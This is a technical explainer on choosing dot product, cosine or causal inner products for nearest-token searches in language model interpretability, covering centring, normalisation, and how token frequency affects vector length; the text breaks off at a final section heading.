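# Choosing the similarity measure for nearest-token searches: dot product, cosine and causal inner products

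## What does a nearest-token search compute?

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are the words, word pieces and symbols in the model's fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token and each stretch of context as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Meta's LLaMA-2, released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and its seven-billion-parameter version uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

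Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside language models, often find a direction in a model's vector space that seems to represent a concept, such as male to female or French to Spanish. Because a direction is just a list of numbers, they interpret it by looking up the tokens whose vectors are nearest to it, which is called a nearest-token search. "Nearest" can be defined in several ways, and different definitions can lead to different top results.

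### From text to probabilities

The model first maps each token to its input embedding, a vector learned in training. Each layer then adds to this vector, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The result at any layer is the hidden state, the model's representation of the context so far. After the last layer, a final normalisation rescales the vector to produce the final hidden state h.

Every token y also has a second vector, the unembedding vector u_y. The model multiplies h and u_y coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. This dot product, h·u_y, is the token's logit, or raw score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

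P(y | h) = exp(h·u_y) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(h·u_z) over every token z in the vocabulary.

Z is the same for all tokens, so the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is e (about 2.7) times as probable. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Some models use a single matrix of token vectors for both input and output, which is called weight tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2 and Gemma as tied and Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 as untied. Qwen3 models with up to four billion parameters are tied, while those with eight billion or more are not. Tying is now found mostly in small models, though *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) still lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as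 tied.

In an untied model the two matrices have little in common. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's input embedding with the same token's unembedding vector in an untied OLMo-1B and found a mean cosine of 0.012, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. After they fitted the best linear map from one matrix to the other, the mean was still only 0.574. So a search through the input embeddings of such a model is a different search from one through its unembedding vectors. The single matrix of a tied model takes after the output side: in the tied OLMo-1B it matched the untied model's unembedding vectors at 0.719 and its input embeddings at 0.525, again after a linear map. (The two models saw different versions of the training data, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

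### Where concept directions come from

The oldest method is to subtract word vectors. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) took pairs such as "king" and "queen" and averaged the differences between their unembedding vectors. They had only 11 usable pairs for male to female, because both words in a pair must be single tokens.

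Other researchers instead subtract hidden states, usually called activations. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, ran 205,200 short stories about 171 emotions through Gemma-2-27B. The vector for an emotion is the average hidden state over its stories, minus the average over all emotions.

A probe is a small linear classifier trained to detect a concept in a hidden state, and its weights also form a direction. A steering vector is any vector added to the hidden state while the model runs to push the output towards a concept. Probes and differences of activations both need labelled examples of the concept, and *AbsTopK* (2025) points out this limitation for differences of activations. Sparse autoencoders, which need no labelled examples, are auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild hidden states from a large set of features,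 only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it in the hidden state, and a decoder vector, which adds it to the reconstruction.

These directions belong to two different spaces, depending on how the vector combines with a hidden state. A context-side direction v can be added to a hidden state, as with steering vectors, decoder vectors and differences of activations. A token-side direction w can be multiplied with a hidden state to get a number, as the model does with u_y. Differences of unembedding vectors are also token-side.

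A probe's weight vector w is trained on hidden states, but it is used like an unembedding vector, by taking its dot product with a hidden state h. Park and colleagues make the link precise by showing that the log-odds of "queen" over "king" equal h·(u_queen − u_king), so a direction built from word pairs already acts as a probe for the concept. A fitted probe can still differ from that direction. For example, if French text in the training sample were mostly about men, a fitted probe for gender could also pick up the language, which the word-pair direction would not.

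By the same test, an autoencoder's encoder vector is token-side, and an input embedding is context-side because it is the first hidden state. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, therefore run two searches for every feature. The first compares the decoder vector with unembedding vectors to find the tokens that the feature promotes, and the second compares the encoder vector with input embeddings to find the tokens that activate it. In a tied model, both searches use the same stored token vectors, as unembeddings in the first and as input embeddings in the second.

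### Which comparisons need a chosen inner product

An inner product defines lengths and angles in a vector space by assigning a number to each pair of vectors. The ordinary dot product is one example. Any other has the form aᵀMb, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length.

Pairing a context-side vector v with u_y doesn't require choosing M, because the model already takes the dot product of the final hidden state with u_y to compute the logit of token y. Adding v to the final hidden state h changes that logit by exactly v·u_y, since (h + v)·u_y = h·u_y + v·u_y.

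The model never multiplies two token-side vectors together, and Park and colleagues show why this leaves open how to compare a token-side w with u_y. If we replace every u_y by Au_y, for any invertible matrix A, and every h by A⁻ᵀh (the transposed inverse of A applied to h), the two matrices cancel in h·u_y, so every probability stays the same. The training objective depends on the vectors only through those probabilities, so it has the same value for both versions. A context-side v changes as h does, so v·u_y also stays the same. But w·u_y becomes (Aw)·(Au_y), where the matrices generally don't cancel.

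A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Take u_a = (3, 0), u_b = (0, 2) and w = (1, 1). The dot products with w are 3 and 2, so token a ranks first. If A doubles the second coordinate, the vectors become (3, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2). The dot products are then 3 and 8, so token b ranks first, even though the model's predictions have not changed. If w were a context-side direction, it would instead become (1, ½), and the dot products would stay at 3 and 2.

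*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) makes the same point about earlier layers. Only the pairing of a token's vector with a change in the hidden state is independent of coordinates there. A change of coordinates alters the angles between token vectors unless it amounts to a rotation and a uniform rescaling. The problem also arises when comparing two context-side vectors, for example when someone looks up a steering vector among the input embeddings.

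### The measures

Here x is the direction, whichever side it comes from, |x| is its norm (its length), and θ is the angle between x and u_y.

| Measure | Formula | Nearest token |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | x·u_y = \|x\| \|u_y\| cos θ | highest value |
| Euclidean distance | \|x − u_y\|, the square root of \|x\|² + \|u_y\|² − 2 x·u_y | lowest value |
| Cosine similarity | x·u_y / (\|x\| \|u_y\|) = cos θ | highest value |
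| Causal inner product | xᵀΣ⁻¹u_y | highest value |

Park and colleagues proposed the causal inner product for token-side vectors. It is defined so that concepts that can vary independently, such as English to French and male to female, are at right angles. They estimate it with the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary.

Euclidean distance, the everyday sense of "near", fits this task badly. A concept direction has no natural length, and doubling it changes its distance to every token, possibly by enough to reorder them. The model's output layer does not use distance either. Cosine removes the length of both vectors, but norms depend on the coordinates, so dividing by |u_y| makes the ranking depend on the choice of inner product again, even when x is context-side.

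### The search, step by step

1. Choose a token matrix: the unembedding vectors for what a direction promotes in the output, the input embeddings for what it resembles at the input.
2. Decide what to do about the final normalisation, whose learned scaling sits between the last layer and the unembedding.
3. Compute the chosen measure between the direction and every token in the vocabulary.
4. Sort the tokens by score.
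5. Keep the top k. This is the neighbour list. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, keep 20 tokens; Liu and Deng print ten.

The normalisation can change the list of nearest tokens, though papers tend to say little about it. Let r be the hidden state after the last layer. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of r's coordinates, divides by a scale s(r) that measures their spread, multiplies coordinate j by a learned gain γ_j, and adds a learned bias β_j. RMSNorm, which Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 use, skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates.

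If a researcher adds v to r in an RMSNorm model and s(r) stays fixed, the logit of token y changes by v·(γ⊙u_y)/s(r), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) makes the assumption of a fixed s(r) explicit. The divisor is the same for every token, so it cannot affect the order, but the gain γ can. Analysts therefore "fold" the gain in, replacing each u_y by γ⊙u_y before the search. For LayerNorm, Murphy and Brostow also fold in the mean subtraction. The software library TransformerLens has built-in steps for folding and for centring, which subtracts the vocabulary mean μ from every unembedding vector (*transformer_lens.weight_processing module*). Centring subtracts the same v·μ from every dot product with v, so it doesn't change the ranking by dot product.

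Unlike the harmless changes of coordinates, folding in the gain can change the scores, because it alters u_y and leaves v alone. Skipping it omits a step that the model performs, and the more the gain varies across coordinates, the further the resulting scores can be from the correct ones. The stored weight is not always the gain. Gemma-2, for example, multiplies by one plus the learned weight, and Hollowell handles this convention explicitly when reading the emotion vectors through the unembedding.

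A token-side direction should be compared with unembedding vectors in the matching form. These are the raw vectors if the direction is a difference of raw unembedding vectors, and the folded vectors if it is a probe trained on r, before the normalisation.

Arad and colleagues, like Liu and Deng, instead pass the decoder vector by itself through the whole normalisation. With RMSNorm this gives the same dot-product order as folding, since it only adds a positive rescaling. With LayerNorm it also adds the bias β. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) separates out the bias's contribution, u_y·β, which gives each token the same score whatever the input. A search for the effect of v should leave this term out, because it does not depend on v.

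Neither route accounts for how adding v also changes s(r), which rescales all the existing logits. Liu and Deng acknowledge that normalising one feature alone is an approximation. They tested it on attention scores, not token lists, and found mean rank correlations of roughly 0.88 to 0.98. Some models also squash the logits afterwards, as Gemma-4 does with a "softcap", but this doesn't change their order if the squashing function always increases with the score.

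If v comes from a middle layer, the remaining layers will transform it before it reaches the output. The logit lens, the simplest method, treats v as if it arrived unchanged. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens use a sample of text to fit a map from the middle layer to the last one, and the choice of sample can change the result. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen et al., 2026) decoded the same hidden states of Ministral-3-8B with two Jacobian lenses, one fitted on English and one on Chinese. At one layer, the two lenses disagreed on the top token for every prompt, while lenses refitted in the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts. A surprising neighbour list from a middle layer may therefore be due more to the lens than to the similarity measure.

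### What readers infer from the list

Most readers use the list as a label. In Liu and Deng's sample, the top ten tokens for one autoencoder feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest", and most people would readily call it a feature for cold. Such labels can be ambiguous because words are. As He and colleagues point out, "bug" has one unembedding vector for both the insect and the software fault, so a reader who sees it in a list can't tell which sense put it there.

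Many readers also conclude that strengthening the direction will make the model produce the listed tokens. Liu and Deng tested a version of this on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They switched off features with coherent lists on prompts where those features were strongly active, and measured the change in the top-listed token's logit. Depending on the layer, the median change was 0.8 to 7.1 logits, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features of similar norm without coherent lists.

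Arad and colleagues got less encouraging results when they amplified features in Gemma-2 on a neutral prompt and checked whether the listed tokens became probable. Amplifying a late-layer feature whose list held forms of "hair" steered the model into fluent sentences about hair. A layer 8 feature whose list held forms of "primary" did nothing at moderate strength, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". Features in the first half of the network mostly behaved like the layer 8 feature. Their lists matched the words that activated them, but amplifying them had almost no effect on the output.

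The two results are compatible, because a token's logit can rise while the token remains unlikely. Raising the logit by one multiplies the token's odds by about 2.7, so a token that began at one in a million still has a probability of only about 2.7 in a million.

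## Why can two measures rank the same tokens differently?

A token's vector can have a high dot product with a direction because it points the same way or because it is long. Cosine similarity ignores length. The causal inner product still depends on length, but measures it after rescaling the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction.

### Three tokens, three winners

Suppose a model's unembedding vectors have only two coordinates. Over the whole vocabulary, their mean μ is (0, 0) and their covariance matrix Σ is diag(4, 1), so the first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The direction is w = (1, 1), and three of the tokens are a, b and c.

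| Token | Vector | Norm | Dot product | Cosine | Causal inner product | Causal cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (4, 0) | 4.00 | **4.0** | 0.707 | 1.00 | 0.447 |
| b | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 3.0 | 0.949 | **2.25** | 0.976 |
| c | (1, 0.9) | 1.35 | 1.9 | **0.999** | 1.15 | **0.999** |

Token a ranks first by dot product because its vector is the longest, even though it points 45 degrees away from w. Token c ranks first by cosine because its vector points almost exactly along w, even though it is only about a third as long as a's.

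Token b wins on the causal inner product, wᵀΣ⁻¹u_y. Σ⁻¹ is diag(¼, 1), so the score is a quarter of the token's first coordinate plus its second. Token a is nonzero only in the first coordinate, where the vocabulary varies most, so its score drops from 4 to 1. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes an equivalent method, which whitens every vector by multiplying it by Σ^(−1/2) and then takes the ordinary dot product. In the example, whitening halves every first coordinate, so the direction w becomes (0.5, 1) and the tokens become (2, 0), (0.5, 2) and (0.5, 0.9).

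Whitening makes the spread of the tokens equal in every direction, but individual tokens can still differ in length. The whitened b is still twice as long as the whitened c. The causal cosine divides by these lengths, which puts c first again. It agrees with the ordinary cosine here because c is almost parallel to w, and a linear change of coordinates keeps parallel vectors parallel. When no token is that close to parallel to w, the two cosines can also disagree.

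Ram and Gray (2012), in *Maximum Inner-Product Search using Tree Data-structures*, drew a similar picture in the plane, where the best matches by dot product, cosine and Euclidean distance were three different points. They showed that the three measures must agree if all the candidate vectors have the same norm. Their algebra also shows that the token closest to x in Euclidean distance has the largest x·u_y − |u_y|²/2. The second term penalises long token vectors by an amount that doesn't depend on x. As x gets longer, this penalty matters less, and the Euclidean ranking approaches the dot-product ranking. In the example, c is closest to w, b is closest to 2w, and a is closest to 10w.

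Differences in length can even keep a token from being its own nearest neighbor under the dot product. With u_c as the query, the dot products with a, b and c are 4, 2.8 and 1.81, so c ranks last. Bruch (2024), in *Foundations of Vector Retrieval*, proves that this becomes unlikely in high dimensions if the coordinates are independent with mean zero, but only some of the real collections of vectors he tested fit that result.

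### The reversal condition

In the dot product, |x| |u_y| cos θ_y, the factor |x| is the same for every token and has no effect on the order. Take two tokens a and b whose cosines are both positive. Token a beats b on the dot product when |u_a| cos θ_a is greater than |u_b| cos θ_b, which we can rearrange as |u_a| / |u_b| > cos θ_b / cos θ_a. Token a loses to b on cosine when cos θ_b / cos θ_a is greater than 1. So the two measures disagree in this way exactly when

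|u_a| / |u_b| > cos θ_b / cos θ_a > 1.

The dot product ranks a above b while cosine ranks b above a when b has the higher cosine and the ratio of a's length to b's is greater than the ratio of b's cosine to a's. In the example, a is 1.79 times as long as b, while b's cosine is 1.34 times a's. For b and c, the length and cosine ratios are 1.66 and 1.05, and for a and c they are 2.97 and 1.41. Every pair meets the condition, so cosine ranks the three tokens in the reverse of their dot-product order.

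A token with a positive cosine outranks one with a negative cosine under both measures, because the dot product and the cosine have the same sign. Among tokens with negative cosines, extra length lowers a token's dot-product rank. Long vectors therefore gather at the bottom of the dot-product list as well as the top, which matters to anyone who reads the bottom as the opposite of the concept.

The causal inner product and the causal cosine rank two tokens differently under the same condition, with whitened norms and angles in place of the ordinary ones. No single ratio of lengths determines when the dot product and the causal inner product disagree, because Σ⁻¹ changes the weight of each coordinate. For example, a token at (2, 1) has the same norm as b and makes the same angle with w, so it ties with b on both the dot product and cosine, but it scores 1.5 on the causal inner product and b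 scores 2.25.

### Why small differences in length are often enough

The longest vector in the example is three times as long as the shortest. Real token vectors can be more uniform in length, though they still vary, partly with how common the token is. According to *Mapping the semantic void*, a forum post about the open model GPT-J, its 50,257 token vectors mostly lie in a fuzzy shell around the origin, with an average radius of about 2. But a small difference in length is enough to reverse the order of two tokens if their cosines are close, as they often are near the top of the list.

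If the token vectors are spread evenly over all directions, their cosines with a random direction unrelated to the vocabulary have mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. To show this, we can rotate the space so that the random direction lies along the first axis. Its cosine with a token is then the first coordinate of the token's vector after scaling to length 1. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. Bruch uses the same symmetry argument to show that dot products between random vectors of limited length shrink towards zero as d grows.

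For d = 4,096 the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the best cosine is typically about 0.064, the tenth best 0.053 and the hundredth best 0.043. The tenth token ranks above the first by dot product if its vector is about 20% longer, and the hundredth if its vector is about 50% longer. These percentages depend only on the ratios between the cosines. With 768 dimensions all the cosines would be about 2.3 times as large, but the tenth token would still need only 20% more length.

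Liu, Yan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Proximity Graph based Maximum Inner Product Search*, measured how strongly vector length affects dot-product searches on four real datasets: music ratings, word vectors and two image collections. They found the exact top ten results for 1,000 queries on each dataset. The longest 5% of vectors filled between 87.5% and 100% of the top-ten places. On the music data, the longest 5% filled 89.5%, although a vector at the 95th percentile of length was only 1.16 times the median length.

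A difference of that size has little effect when only two vectors are compared. Liu and colleagues calculated that the longer of two random vectors has the larger dot product with a probability of only 0.56 when both dot products are positive. They argue that the number of competing vectors explains much of the gap, because a vector of modest length must outscore every longer one to rank first. When they kept only a random sample of one image collection, which left the distribution of lengths unchanged, the longest vectors made up a smaller share of the top results.

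The number of competitors probably isn't the whole explanation. If the longest 5% of the music vectors were exactly 1.16 times as long as all the others, and every vector pointed in a random direction, those longest vectors would fill only about 30% of the top-ten places. Some of the remaining gap may come from vectors that are even longer, and some from the structure of the data, such as an offset that all the vectors share.

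Switching measures changes the list of nearest tokens less for a direction that matches a group of related tokens than for a random one, because the related tokens have much higher cosines than the rest. For example, a direction for cold might have a cosine of about 0.30 with several dozen words for cold things and at most 0.064 with unrelated tokens. An unrelated token would need a vector almost five times as long as theirs to overtake those words on the dot product, so both measures would fill the list with words for cold. The order could still differ, because a word with a cosine of 0.28 overtakes one with 0.30 on the dot product if its vector is just over 7% longer.

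Bruch makes a similar distinction for vector search in general. If the data form clusters and the query falls inside one, it makes sense to ask which cluster is nearest, but the ranking within that cluster may still be unstable. The common theme of a list is therefore safer evidence for labelling a direction than the top-ranked token.

### Centring the tokens

The example assumed that the mean token vector μ was zero, but in trained models it usually isn't. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) describes a shared shift of the token vectors away from the origin. It cites earlier work that traces this shift to the way Adam, a widely used training algorithm, scales its updates by the size of past gradients.

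Subtracting μ from every token vector leaves a dot-product ranking unchanged. According to *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026), it also leaves the token probabilities and the prediction loss unchanged if the unembedding has no bias terms. With a softcap, the probabilities no longer stay exactly the same. A ranking by the causal inner product is also unchanged. Σ measures spread around the mean, so it stays the same when the whole vocabulary shifts, and every score falls by the same amount, xᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

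Centring does change cosines, because it changes the length and angle of every token vector. The example shows this if we add an offset of (0, 3) to every token vector, so that μ becomes (0, 3), and keep w = (1, 1).

| Token | Vector with offset | Dot product | Cosine with offset | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (4, 3) | **7.0** | **0.990** | 0.707 |
| b | (1, 5) | 6.0 | 0.832 | 0.949 |
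| c | (1, 3.9) | 4.9 | 0.861 | **0.999** |

The offset raises every dot product by 3, so their order stays the same, but it changes the cosine ranking from c, b, a to a, c, b. Since the offset has no effect on the model's predictions, this is a good reason to centre the tokens before computing cosines.

The effect can be large in real models. Stollenwerk and colleagues trained small language models with up to 221 million parameters and compared the final hidden states with the token vectors. In the runs most prone to runaway logits, the hidden states were aligned with μ and so had a sizeable cosine with almost every token. Removing this shared component by centring sharply reduced the largest cosine.

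Centring should also come before normalising. If the vectors are divided by their uncentred norms first, the offset affects how each one is scaled, and subtracting it later cannot undo this. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* follows this order when it lists the tokens most associated with each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. The paper reports that normalising reduced the weight of less interpretable tokens, and that centring first preserved statistical properties related to the tokens' probabilities.

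### Centring the query

Subtracting μ from the query, by contrast, lowers the dot product with each token y by μ·u_y. This amount varies from token to token, so the subtraction can change both the dot-product and cosine rankings. For example, if the query is token c with its offset, (1, 3.9), its dot products with a, b and c are 15.7, 20.5 and 16.2, so b ranks first. Subtracting μ changes the query to (1, 0.9) and the dot products to 6.7, 5.5 and 4.5, so a ranks first.

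Many concept directions don't need mean-centering. The two copies of μ cancel in a difference such as u_queen − u_king, and the mean hidden state cancels when researchers subtract one average activation from another. Centering matters when the query is a single token's vector or a plain average of hidden states.

For an average of hidden states, the vector to subtract is the mean hidden state, not μ, which belongs to the other space. This mean can be large. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged each token's hidden states over many contexts in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, then compared these averages with their overall mean. In GPT-2, the norm of the overall mean grew from 35 to 379 across the layers. The distance between a token's average and the overall mean was typically about 0.8 times that norm in the early and middle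 layers, but only 0.3 times at the last layer. In Gemma-2's deeper layers, the ratio was 0.6 to 0.7. If a researcher searches with such an average without subtracting the mean, the list will partly reflect which tokens the model favours in an average context, regardless of the concept.

### The GPT-Neo offset

The comments on *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a forum post, describe a model in which the offset determined every search result. One commenter used each token's vector as a query and looked for the token with the highest dot product. In GPT-2 small, nearly every search returned the query token itself. In GPT-Neo 125M, an open model of about the same size, every search returned the token with the longest vector. Both models have tied embeddings, so the queries and candidates came from the same matrix.

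The same commenter reported an average cosine of 0.960 between pairs of tokens in GPT-Neo, compared with 0.225 in GPT-2 small. A token's cosine with itself is 1, so by the reversal condition a token at 0.96 needs a vector only about 4% longer to win. A reply in the thread then identified the cause. GPT-Neo's token vectors had an average norm of 11.4, and their mean had a norm of 11. Subtracting the mean brought the average cosine down from 0.93 to 0.0024. (The thread doesn't explain the small difference between 0.960 and 0.93.)

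These figures are consistent. If each vector is μ plus a deviation, and the deviations point in unrelated directions, the average cosine should be about 11²/11.4², or 0.93. The deviations have an average squared length of about 11.4² − 11², or 9, so when a token's own vector is the query, its deviation adds about 9 to its score. But the query also contains μ, so each extra unit along μ adds 11 to any token's score. A token can outscore the query token by extending about 0.8 units further along μ.

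Subtracting μ from the query removes the bonus for extra length along μ, so most tokens should again be the top result when their own vector is the query. Centring only the candidates would not have helped, because that never changes a dot-product ranking. A query made from the difference between two GPT-Neo token vectors would not have had the problem, since μ cancels, although a cosine search with that difference would still need centred candidates.

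*Mech Interp Puzzle 1* (Nanda, 2023) later set the GPT-Neo result as an exercise and gave an average cosine of about 0.3 for GPT-2 small. By the same arithmetic, the offset accounts for between a fifth and a third of the average squared length in GPT-2 small, compared with more than 90% in GPT-Neo. The remainder in GPT-2 is large enough for a search from a token to return that token. Nanda concludes that both the dot product and cosine depend on where zero is, and that zero may not mean anything in a space of token vectors. He usually centres his data, but does not treat this as a universal rule. He suspects that the offset helps GPT-Neo control the scale of its normalisation layers, but says he has no good explanation for why other models are so different.

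After centring, the cosines between GPT-Neo's token vectors average only 0.0024 because positive and negative values nearly cancel, but their average absolute value is 0.18. For random vectors, that value would be about 0.03 in GPT-Neo's 768 dimensions and would reach 0.18 in only about 20 dimensions. Much of the variation in the vocabulary must therefore lie along relatively few directions. Whitening with Σ removes this imbalance, but subtracting the mean does not.

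## How does token frequency enter a dot-product ranking?

A token's frequency in the training text affects its dot-product scores in two ways. It influences the length of the token's vector, and a longer vector gives a larger score at the same angle to the query. It also influences the vector's position along one direction, the frequency direction. A query with a positive component along this direction raises the scores of common tokens, while a negative component raises the scores of rare ones.

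### Both routes in one formula

Let f be a vector of length 1 along the frequency direction, pointing towards the common tokens. We can write any context-side direction as v = αf + v⊥, where α is the size of its component along f and v⊥ is the remainder, at right angles to f. A centred token vector splits in the same way, into u_y − μ = a_y f + u⊥_y. Parts at right angles contribute nothing to a dot product, so

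v·u_y = v·μ + α a_y + |v⊥| |u⊥_y| cos θ_y,

where θ_y is the angle between the two remainders. The first term is the same for every token. The second depends on the token's position along the frequency direction and vanishes if v is at right angles to f. In the third, the length of u⊥_y multiplies the match between the token and the rest of the query.

Suppose v⊥ has length 1. The scores below leave out the shared term v·μ.

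| Token | a_y | Length of u⊥_y | cos θ_y | Score if α = 0 | Score if α = 0.1 | Score if α = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic | −1 | 1 | 0.30 | **0.30** | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Very common | 3 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.32** | −0.28 |
| Rare and long | −3 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 | **0.50** |

When α is 0.1, the query is still within six degrees of a right angle to f, but the very common token ranks first despite barely matching the rest of the query. When α is −0.1, the rare token ranks first because its length doubles a weak match and its position along f adds 0.3 to the dot product.

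The model fixes the total v·u_y but not this split, because a change of coordinates can shift part of the score from one term to the other. Correlating the scores v·u_y with the logarithm of each token's count across the whole vocabulary provides a check that doesn't depend on coordinates. This correlation can miss the effect of length, because long vectors spread to both ends of the ranking. A better test for length is to correlate the absolute value of the centred score with the token's count.

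### What the training loss does to a token's vector

Take one position in the training text, with final hidden state h and actual next token t. The standard training objective, the cross-entropy loss, is −log P(t | h), which equals −h·u_t + log Z. Its gradient with respect to u_y is (P(y | h) − 1)h if y is the actual next token and P(y | h)h if it is not. Gradient descent moves each vector against its gradient, so with a learning rate η,

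- u_t changes by +η(1 − P(t | h))h,
- every other u_y changes by −ηP(y | h)h.

Training therefore pulls the correct token's vector towards the hidden state and pushes every other token's vector away in proportion to the probability the model gave that token.

A token that makes up one in a million of the training text gets one pull for every 999,999 pushes. Each push is small, so their effect depends on their total size rather than their number. An untrained model with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives each token a probability of about 1 in 50,000, so the pushes on the one-in-a-million token add up to about 20 times its pulls. For a token that makes up 1% of the text, the pulls add up to about 500 times the pushes.

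Early in training, common tokens move towards the average hidden state and rare tokens move away from it. This alone is enough to create a frequency direction. A token's net movement slows as the model's average probability for it approaches its true frequency, because the pulls and pushes then have equal total weight. The vector still moves towards hidden states where the token occurs more often than the model predicts and away from those where it occurs less often, and this movement is how the token's meaning enters its vector.

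Either common or rare tokens could still end up with longer vectors, because a vector can grow by moving towards the average hidden state or away from it. Under plain gradient descent, the 1% token's vector would at first move about 500 times as fast as the one-in-a-million token's, which would favour long vectors for common tokens. But Adam divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so a vector with tiny but steady gradients can still take steps of nearly normal size.

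Rare words can also benefit from long vectors because their probability sometimes has to rise much further above its average. A word that makes up 5% of all text can never become more than 20 times as probable as its average, a rise of 3 in log-probability. A surname that makes up one in a million tokens may have to become several hundred thousand times as probable right after the matching first name, a rise of about 13. Longer vectors make such large changes in the logit easier. However, the probability of a common word can also fall very far below its average, since "the" is almost impossible right after another "the". This reason for long vectors also doesn't apply to tokens that never occur in the training text, because their probability never needs to rise.

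### Initial length, weight decay and tying

Before training, developers usually fill the token matrices with random numbers. If each of d coordinates has standard deviation s, every vector starts with a length close to s√d. For example, s = 0.02 and d = 2,048 give a length of about 0.9, and few tokens differ from this by more than a few percent. Any larger relationship between length and frequency must come from training.

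Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, a vector that received no gradient would shrink to about 5% of its initial length after 100,000 steps. A rare token could therefore end up with a very short vector if weight decay outweighs its gradient updates, or a long one if the updates outweigh the decay. Some developers exempt token vectors from weight decay, in which case a vector that receives little gradient roughly keeps its initial length. So two models trained on the same text could show opposite relationships between vector length and token frequency.

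An input embedding's gradient is nonzero only if its token appears in the text that the model is reading, whereas every position of the training text moves every unembedding vector at least slightly. As expected, Lopardo and colleagues found that the unembedding vectors in an untied OLMo-1B changed direction more than the input embeddings. After 20,000 training steps, the unembedding vectors had an average cosine of about 0.56 with their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input embeddings.

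In a tied model, both kinds of gradient act on the same vectors. The output side supplied about 70% of the total gradient norm in the first 1,000 steps of training a tied OLMo-1B. When Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input side's gradients by five, the tied matrix's cosine similarity after alignment rose from 0.216 to 0.222 with an untied model's input embeddings and fell from 0.384 to 0.369 with its unembedding vectors. These changes are small and come from single training runs, but they are in the expected direction. The vector lengths in a tied matrix should therefore mostly resemble those of unembedding vectors.

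### Measured lengths

The published measurements cover a few models. Lopardo and colleagues plotted length against frequency in the two versions of OLMo-1B. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) measured the variance of each token vector's coordinates in GPT-2 small, which is a close proxy for squared length. *Weighted Sampling for Masked Language Modeling* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) grouped tokens by frequency in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one.

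| Model and matrix | Finding |
|---|---|
| OLMo-1B untied, unembedding vectors | Length rises with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then falls |
| OLMo-1B tied, shared matrix | Same pattern |
| OLMo-1B untied, input embeddings | Most lengths stay between 0.8 and 1.0, near their initial values |
| GPT-2 small, shared matrix | Rarer tokens have higher variance (rank correlation with token count −0.63) |
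| BERT-base, token embeddings | Mean length is 0.97 for the 100 most common tokens, 1.05 for ranks 100 to 500, 1.22 for ranks 500 to 5,000 and 1.36 for ranks 5,000 to 10,000 |

The OLMo plots show that rare tokens can have shorter unembedding vectors than moderately common ones. But they show the models after 10,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens of text, which is early in training, so we can't tell from them whether this lasts until the end. The 10,000 occurrences were counted in a separate sample of English text, so that number is not a threshold that carries over to other models.

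In GPT-2 and BERT, rare tokens have longer vectors than common ones. BERT's vectors for tokens ranked 5,000 to 10,000 by frequency are about 41% longer on average than those for the 100 most common tokens. By the reversal condition, a very common token would need a cosine about 41% higher than that of a token in this rarer group to match its dot product. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT further on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text, choosing the hidden words to train it more on those it predicted badly. The mean length for ranks 5,000 to 10,000 barely changed, from 1.364 to 1.362. So this relationship was not easy to undo late in training, at least with the low learning rate they used.

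Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, cite earlier work for the claim that frequent tokens have shorter vectors. The rising part of the OLMo curve shows that this isn't always true. Bernas and colleagues measured how far each token's embedding strayed from its average position across versions of a model saved during training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, rare tokens strayed further, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log-frequency. In EuroBERT, a multilingual model that fills in missing words, the correlation was about −0.2 in the smaller version and 0.1 in the larger one. They suggest that EuroBERT's training objective and balanced mix of languages may explain the difference. If rare tokens' vectors move more during training, their places in a neighbour list probably also change more from one saved version to the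 next.

### Which tokens benefit from length

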